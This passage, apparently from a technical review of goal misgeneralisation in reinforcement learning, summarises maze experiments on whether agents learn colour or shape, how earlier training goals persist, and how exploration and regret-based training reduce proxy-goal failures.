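Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did the same for the yellow-line maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed a problem with the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. Objects that survived were one to four pixels in size. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore have come from not seeing the red line.

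They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. It was a 5 by 5 grid of cells with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

They measured which object each agent reached first and how long it took. A competent agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so the times distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. Competent agents stepped on an invisible object by accident in about 20% of runs, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

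The first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, trained on a yellow line against patterned backgrounds. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

An average would hide this. If half of the agents always chose the line and the other half always chose the gem, the mean preference would be 50%, though no agent would have that preference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in models trained to add numbers, which succeed with some random seeds and fail with others.

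### What the agents see as yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the split by how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue. (These are part of the input, unlike the channels inside the network in the previous section.) Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

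| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. When the line is green, the same agent sees both objects. If it has learned anything about shape, it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. Training doesn't favour either channel, so which one an agent relies on can depend on the random seed.

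To test this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if agents used both channels. An agent's preference for green over red also helped predict whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

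The remaining 44% shows that the choice of channel isn't the whole explanation, and another result makes this clearer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a hundred agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected all the agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, because both are visible in the red channel and only one is a line. Instead, about half went to the line and half to the gem, and the researchers don't know why. Some of these networks may have learned to look for red without green, which would make a yellow line a poor match.

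The agents trained on red lines also stepped on blue or green lines less often than they would have by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest the agents may have mistaken these lines for walls. If so, an unfamiliar object can change both what an agent treats as a goal and what it treats as an obstacle.

### One agent in five hundred

To look for rare behaviour, researchers trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in the red, green and blue channels, and offered each agent 11 different pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only competent agent to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines and did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

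A search through 512 agents will find some oddities, but chance in the test can explain only the small preferences, not the strong ones. Each agent played 1,000 levels per pair, which puts the standard error of a preference below two percentage points. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all these preferences were between 45% and 50%, and the researchers dismiss the cycle as noise.

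A behaviour that occurs in one agent out of 512 would be missing from 98% of studies that train ten agents. A study would need to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The seed changed both the initial weights and the training mazes, so these experiments don't show which of the two made an agent unusual.

### Testing preferences between 24 objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly repeated the same training with new seeds. Brown and Young gave almost every agent a different training history and asked whether that history could predict what the agent would do with new objects.

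The mazes had 8 by 8 cells, each with a 20% chance of being a wall, and the program discarded any maze with unreachable open cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended after 200 steps. The border blocked moves off the grid but didn't appear in the agent's input.

The 12 goal objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object with PPO for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a red or black goal. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in total. For later analyses, they added 190 agents trained with a *distractor*, a second object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

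The test added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young scored the objects with the *Elo* system, which rates chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches A rather than B is

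P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

This rules out circular preferences and also constrains how strong the preferences can be. If the agent chooses A over B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 75% of the time (3 to 1), it must choose A over C about 92% of the time (12 to 1).

The scores were calculated from three quarters of the pairs and tested on the rest. Excluding near ties, 89.73% of the predictions about which object the agent reached more often were correct. Guessing would be right half of the time.

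An agent could choose this consistently without comparing the objects or ranking them anywhere in its network. If each object attracts the agent with a fixed strength, regardless of what else is in the maze, the choices will also fit a set of scores. Reaching neither object also had a score, and most objects scored below it, so agents were often more likely to run out of time than to reach a given object. The scores don't show whether the agents were stuck at a wall, looping or wandering when time ran out.

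### Old goals persist

Agents trained on two goals in sequence kept preferences from the first. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, much more than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparable agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

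The second-stage mazes in this example contained no blue diamonds, so the reward there did nothing to remove the old preference. That preference could still fade as the network's weights changed.

An old preference can also make a new one harder to learn. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The first agent already tended to go to red objects, so it could earn reward in the new mazes without learning much about crosses. Brown and Young compare this with *blocking* in animal learning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

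### Predicting preferences from the training history

To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It simulates training on a few numbers that stand for the agent's preferences, instead of on the network's 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

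p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training raises the objective

J = p + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The term in brackets is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming completely reliable. The constant τ determines how much this matters. Each step of training on goal g changes the value of a feature f by

Δv(f) = K(f, g) × (1 − τv(g)) × p(1 − p)

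K measures how strongly training on the goal affects the feature, much as the neural tangent kernel did for pairs of states and actions. The changes stop when v(g) reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, including τ and those that determine K, to their data and used the same values for every agent. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training stops when v(g) reaches 1.43, at which point the agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

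For example, with the fitted numbers, a red cross starts training at a value of −1.38, so p is 0.20. The last two factors multiply to (1 + 0.97) × 0.16, or 0.315. K is 8.47 for "cross" and 4.10 for "red", so the first step adds 2.67 to the value of "cross" and 1.29 to that of "red". This raises the red cross's value past 1.43, and later steps remove the excess in the same proportions. Overall, "cross" gains 1.90 and "red" gains 0.92, so the shape accounts for about two thirds of the increase.

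Repeating the calculation for other histories gives these values:

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The last row reproduces both effects. "Diamond" keeps most of its value after the second stage. "Cross" ends far lower than in the second row, partly because "red" had already brought the red cross close to the value at which training stops.

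If these agents must choose between a blue cross and a red diamond, the method predicts that the agent trained only on the red cross will reach the blue cross 56% of the time and the red diamond 12% of the time. For the agent that trained on the red diamond first and finished on the red cross, it predicts 6% and 82%.

Brown and Young measured prediction error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for perfect predictions and rises as the predicted probabilities move away from the observed ones. They compared their method with simpler versions of it and with a baseline that gave all three outcomes the same probability. For the middle column, they fitted each method to one-stage agents only and then predicted the choices of two-stage agents. The last column leaves out near ties and episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

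| Method | Error, all agents | Error, one-stage to two-stage | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Same, ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 | 79% |
| Same, with no effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 75% |
| Same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 | 72% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The method's error was 0.153 on agents held out from fitting, so it hadn't simply memorised the data. Using only the last goal gave clearly worse predictions, which confirms that earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the goals made little difference across all agents, although order can have a large effect for particular pairs of goals.

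Fitting a separate score for every object and every agent takes 7,152 numbers and gives an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that gives each object a fixed score. Latent policy gradients use 57 numbers and achieve almost four fifths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so a comparison between two individual agents, such as one with the red diamond in its history and one without, is weak evidence. Averages over many agents are more reliable, but the 96 two-stage agents are copies of only 12 networks, so a quirk in one network may have carried over to all eight of its copies.

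### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, which seems to contradict the yellow-line maze. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a cell in the agent's view | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
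| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Network | Deep residual convolutional network | Same type | Three convolutional layers |
| Training | 200 million steps | 10 million steps for the first 100 agents | 3 million steps per stage |

Brown and Young attribute their result to the network, citing evidence from Ritter and colleagues, among others, that convolutional networks favour shape. But the networks that chose the yellow gem were convolutional too. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea more directly by training a convolutional agent to find objects in a 3D room from one-word instructions. After learning eight shape words and eight colour words, the agent tended to take an ambiguous new word to mean a colour. It took such words to mean shapes only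 after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues conclude that the training data probably matter more than the architecture, and that Ritter and colleagues' networks favoured shape because the photographs they were trained on had mostly shape-based labels.

Other types of network can also favour colour. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the right answer equally well. Three very different architectures, one of them convolutional, relied mainly on colour, with little variation over ten seeds. A simple reason, given in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), is that a network needs to find only one pixel of a colour to recognise it.

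Low resolution probably contributed to the original result, since an object made of one to four pixels has hardly any shape. But shapes were clear in the smaller maze, and most agents there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The particular colours and shapes seem to matter more. In Brown and Young's fit, a feature's influence on its own value is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, and 3.5 for diamonds. It is 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Crosses therefore have more influence than any of the colours, but diamonds have less than red or blue. Consistent with this, the agent trained on a red cross responded more strongly to crosses than to red, and the one trained on a red diamond responded more strongly to red than to diamonds, although both had the same type of network. The finding that shape matters more than colour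 is an average over the objects they chose, and including black made colour look weaker.

The background may be just as important. On black, a red line is invisible in the green channel, so changing an object's colour can make it disappear for an agent that relies on that channel. Brown and Young's open cells can't have been black, because their agents learned to find black objects. If those cells were white, red and blue crosses would look the same in the green channel, and an agent using that channel could follow the shape without noticing the colour. Scimeca and colleagues, who found the strong preference for colour, placed their simple figures on black.

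The results for agents trained on a white line are consistent with this. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so a yellow line remains visible in the red and green channels. Only one of those 512 agents was competent and also strongly preferred the white gem, so colour didn't dominate even in the maze where it had before.

An experiment could settle the question by changing one thing at a time. For instance, it could put Brown and Young's objects on a black background, or use their small network with a yellow line on a white background. Each combination would need many seeds, because a single agent could give either result.

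## Changing the training to test the explanations

Changing an agent's training can test an explanation for its failure as well as improve the agent. If an agent fails in a corner of a maze because it never trained there, training it there should help. If it fails because it learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, more practice at reaching the corner shouldn't help, but training in mazes with the cheese elsewhere should.

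Random opening moves made the Amidar agent more robust, and a larger replay buffer or noisier actions helped agents on the ice in the Frozen T-Maze. But changes like these have several effects at once, so a better score alone doesn't show which effect mattered.

### Practising the test states

In the simplest case, the agent could have practised for the test during training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a five-by-five grid with the goal in the top right corner. The agent starts in the top left corner during training and in the bottom left corner during the test. It receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other move, and it cannot move past the border. The agents were Q-learners with lookup tables, so any failure from the new corner had to come from too little experience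 of the cells in between.

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One group of agents made a random move with a fixed probability. The other used an upper confidence bound (UCB), which means choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the total number of moves so far, N is how many times the agent has tried this action in this state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 10,000 moves, the bonus is about 3c for an action the agent has tried once and 0.1c for one it has tried 1,000 times. A UCB agent therefore keeps going back to cells it has rarely visited. An agent that has settled on the top row and explores only by random moves needs several random moves close together to reach the bottom row.

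Both groups quickly learned the best training route. Over 100 runs, the UCB agents also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the others did worse and varied a lot from run to run. These differences appeared even though the researchers chose the settings of both methods by their test scores.

With a table, more experience was bound to help, because the agent can reach the bottom left corner in training. The improvement confirms that inexperience caused the failure, but it isn't evidence about states the agent can't reach. If a test moves the goal or a doorway, the agent can't reach the test states during training however much it explores, so if exploration still helps, it must be for a reason other than experience of those states.

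### A cross with coloured backgrounds

The small cross-shaped grid of Weltevrede and colleagues shows what that reason could be. The goal is in the centre and each arm is two cells long. Extra links join the ends of neighbouring arms, letting the agent move between them without crossing the goal. In each of the four training contexts, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the whole grid has a different background colour (blue, green, red or magenta). When the background is blue, for instance, the agent starts at the top and should go down.

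With eight cells outside the goal and four colours, there are 32 reachable states. An agent that always takes the shortest route visits only eight of them.

| | Shortest routes only | All reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 8 | 32 |
| Backgrounds on which "down" can be the best move | Blue | Blue, green, red and magenta |
| Best moves predictable from colour alone | 100% | 25% |
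| Best moves predictable from position alone | 100% | 100% |

On the shortest routes, an agent can move perfectly by following the rule "if the background is blue, go down" and three similar rules. These rules are useless on a white background. Once training includes all the reachable states, colour no longer predicts the best move, but position still does, and a rule based on position works on any background. But a network could memorise all 32 combinations of colour and position instead, so it might fail on white.

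Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without an exploration phase at the start of each episode, using 100 seeds for each. The agents without the phase solved the training contexts almost perfectly but didn't reliably solve the same four starts on a white background. The agents with the phase learned more slowly and ended with similar training scores, but did significantly better on the white background.

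Neither group had seen a white background, so familiarity with white can't explain the second group's success. This is evidence for the shortcut explanation. The shortcut closely resembles policy confounding, although the environment contributes to the false correlation by pairing each colour with a starting arm. Because the agent habitually goes straight to the goal, colour then always predicts the best move.

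Weltevrede and colleagues compare the extra states to *data augmentation*, in which researchers train an image classifier on altered copies of images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Here the agent produces its own altered copies by walking to the same cell on four different backgrounds.

### More exploration in Four Rooms

The cross was designed so that this argument would hold. The Four Rooms grid is a less tailored test, because its unreachable contexts have new arrangements of doorways instead of a new colour.

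In their 2023 study of replay buffers, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 contexts for 500,000 steps. The agents began by moving at random and made fewer random moves as training went on. The researchers varied how long this decline lasted, from 50,000 steps to the whole of training, and made the replay buffer large enough to keep all the agents' experience. Across 100 seeds, longer exploration barely changed the training scores, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agents acted optimally. It also improved test scores from new starting positions in the training contexts and with doorways the agents had never seen.

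When training continued to a million steps, test scores began to fall after exploration ended, because the buffer was filling up with the agent's usual routes. Scores kept improving when the researchers instead sampled every state-action pair in the buffer equally often, however many times the agent had experienced it. Apparently, keeping an experience in the buffer is not enough if the agent seldom trains on it.

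They also looked for the part of the network that benefited. They froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, replaced all later layers with a single new one, and briefly retrained the network on the usual routes alone. It quickly regained its earlier scores, and the networks from agents that had explored more kept their advantage in the tests. The benefit therefore lay mostly in how the frozen layers represented the grid. When the researchers froze only the convolutional layers, the network didn't recover in the same way, though it also had more to relearn in the same 4,000 steps. This may help explain the Amidar result, where keeping only the image-processing layers of the more robust agents gave no consistent advantage.

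The convolutional layers padded each edge with values from the opposite side, so the padding couldn't have shown the agents where the border was. The agents could still see the walls.

### When extra experience teaches the wrong values

More experience can also do harm. In their 2024 study, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random moves to a DQN agent's buffer while it trained on 200 Four Rooms contexts. Over 20 seeds, training scores stayed virtually the same and scores in unreachable contexts rose slightly, but the agent's value estimates became less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the network's highest Q-value in each reachable state with the best return possible from there. (The value estimate error in the Amidar study uses the return that the agent goes on to obtain instead.)

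This can happen because the Q-learning update moves an estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which depends on the network's own estimates for the next state. Suppose a random move takes the agent into a cell from which the best possible return is 0.60, but the network estimates 0.90 for an action the agent has never tried. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the update moves the earlier estimate towards 0.89 when it should be 0.59. An agent following its own policy would soon try the overrated action, and the result would correct the network's estimate. If the next move is random too, the agent probably won't try that action, and the error remains.

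Wrong values can also create new shortcuts, since the network may fit them using accidental combinations of position, walls and goal. Extra states therefore break some false correlations but can introduce others. In this experiment, they helped slightly more than they hurt.

### Exploring first and learning afterwards

*Explore-Go* is a training method that Weltevrede and colleagues designed to provide varied states without wrong value estimates. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase that ignores the task's reward and lasts a random number of steps between 0 and a maximum K, which was 50 in the DQN experiments on Four Rooms. The agent then takes over where that phase ended and trains only on what happens from there. Because it follows its own policy from that point, it tries the actions it overrates and corrects its estimates of them.

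The method also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because it changes only the starting states. Agarwal and colleagues' proof about policy-gradient methods likewise assumes that an episode can start in any state.

In Four Rooms, a separate reward for novelty guides the exploration phase. The first time in an episode that the agent takes a given action in a given state, it earns 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has done so in all of training. It earns nothing for repeating the action in that state later in the episode, such as by hitting the same wall again.

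With both DQN and PPO, Explore-Go clearly improved scores in the 200 unreachable contexts. The comparison counted the exploration steps, so the Explore-Go agents did better despite learning from less experience. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested two ways of making a DQN agent explore throughout training. One was a stronger novelty bonus, and the other, from Jiang and colleagues, ran many copies of the agent in parallel with different amounts of exploration. The second method tried more combinations of state and action than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and its test scores were lower.

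When Weltevrede and colleagues also trained the Explore-Go agent on the exploration phase, its value estimates became less accurate and its test scores fell. This suggests that accuracy matters, but the change also altered the mix of states in the buffer. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

Explore-Go also helped in a first-person 3D labyrinth, where the goal had 4 possible positions in training and 14 in the test. Results in Procgen were weaker. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found no clear difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games, including Maze. Results were possibly better in three games and possibly worse in two. The researchers suspect that their exploration phase found few interesting new states. In the three games that seemed to improve, other objects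 move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the agent barely moves. If the researchers are right, the other games were a weak test of whether wider coverage helps.

Jiang and colleagues had more success in Procgen with a method called EDE, which explores where the agent lacks knowledge. It trains several copies of the network's final layers, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. If the copies disagree, more experience should help. If they agree that the return could be high or low, the uncertainty may come from the game itself, and exploring there is less useful. EDE's median test score across Procgen was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. Using both kinds of uncertainty to guide exploration worked significantly worse. EDE's higher scores may not come entirely from better generalisation, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, better exploration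 can also help an agent learn the training levels, which raises its test scores too.

### Looking for levels where the proxy goal fails

If the cheese is always in the corner, no amount of exploration can show an agent whether the reward comes from reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new mazes throughout training, so their agents constantly met unfamiliar layouts. Agents trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner still went to the corner in tests where the cheese was elsewhere, and too little variety in the walls can't explain this.

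If agents have learned a proxy goal, training should have to include levels where the proxy and the real goal come apart. Moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, but in the corner maze the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make rarer exceptions count for more by changing what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises the average return. They proposed minimising the largest *regret*, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

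regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. When exceptions are rare, a policy that always goes to the corner has a small average loss. But if it loses 0.9 in each exception, its largest regret is 0.9, no matter how rare the exceptions are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in an ideal case. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible value of the largest regret is 0. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that loses at most ε in each level, so its average return is within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes after training.

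The guarantee requires that training can include the levels that matter, that the reward is correct in them, and that there is a way to find the levels with high regret. The experiments used two approximate methods to find these levels. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them, while regularly checking new levels from the generator. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. To estimate regret, the researchers either used the best return the agent had ever achieved in a level or solved the level exactly with a separate program.

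In the "cheese in the corner" task, all of these methods taught the agent to fetch the cheese when only 1% of the generator's levels had it away from the corner, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in this maze and two other tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

An ordinary agent still mostly goes to the corner when 1% of its training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, so the failure doesn't require such mazes to be completely new. The regret-based methods used the same generator but trained on these exceptions more often, which fits the explanation that a proxy goal persists when it is rarely punished.

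The methods failed in some cases:

- When exceptions were too rare, the methods found too few of them to train on. With none at all, even ACCEL failed unless its edits could create them.
- In a maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. If an agent has never opened more than two of the three chests, the estimate treats two as the best possible result. The agent then appears to have no regret, and the method neglects the very levels it should repeat.

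All the training in these experiments used the new objective from the start. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second, so an agent that has already learned a proxy goal might be harder to correct.

### One kind of map or four

*Beyond Specialization* tests the effect of variety on a larger scale, using simulated robots that find their way with a laser scanner. Four agents each trained on one type of map and a fifth trained on all four. They all had the same total amount of training, so the fifth had only about a quarter as much practice on each type. These are the shares of 1,000 new maps of each type that the agents completed, averaged over three seeds:

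| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular corridors | Tile-based layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Irregular corridors | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Tile-based layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The fifth agent roughly matched each specialist on that specialist's own type of map, so training on varied maps barely lowered its scores. But it had trained on every type it was tested on, so its scores don't show how it would perform on a fifth type. The specialists' scores on types they hadn't trained on are better evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar maps. The agent trained on tile-based layouts, which combine open areas with narrow corridors, did well on irregular corridors but completed only 58.9% of mazes.

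Unfamiliar open space can also cause capability failures. The maze specialist had learned to drive at a speed suited to corridors. With no walls nearby, it overshot the goal and then circled it until time ran out.

Unfamiliarity can't explain the remaining failures in mazes, since even the maze specialist completed only about three quarters of them. The agent trained on all four types ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes and crashed in only 4.2%. The researchers then compared agents trained on all four types with a reward for progress along a planned route. An agent without extra help completed 70.3% of mazes, adding memory raised this to 81.0%, and showing the agent the next few waypoints of a planned route raised it to 98.8%. These agents therefore needed information about the route more than further variety in training. On a real robot in a maze-like room, an agent without this kind of memory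 drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal, while one with memory entered that dead end once and later found the way.

### What a cure reveals about the cause

A remedy can work for a reason other than the one that motivated it. In the cross, Explore-Go gave the agent four times as many states as the shortest routes contain and also made colour useless for predicting the best move. A control could give another agent just as many states but keep the false correlation, for instance with four shades of blue in the top arm, four shades of green in the next arm, and so on. If that agent still failed on white, the number of states would not explain why Explore-Go worked.

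The regret-based methods need a similar control. They choose levels where the agent does badly, and these may also be harder mazes. A comparison agent could train more often on hard mazes that all have the cheese in the corner. If the agent fails because it learned a proxy goal, this extra training shouldn't teach it to fetch cheese from elsewhere.

Changing the training produces a new agent, so even a well-controlled fix doesn't directly show what was wrong with the old one. Training with the cheese in many places should teach an agent to fetch it, whether the old agent was going to a particular corner or as far up and right as possible. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests on the original agent, such as the permeable wall in CoinRun.

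A remedy that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds, provided it changed what it was meant to change. The endless new wall layouts in the corner maze did so, but Explore-Go's exploration phase in Procgen may not have.

None of these experiments shows whether the physical border itself causes problems. Exploration takes an agent into unfamiliar cells both in corners and in the interior, and the published comparisons average over both. Four Rooms would be a good environment for separating the two kinds of cell, since Weltevrede and colleagues already compute the value error for every reachable state. They could compare the error in cells beside a wall with the error in cells away from one, matched for how often the agent had visited them.
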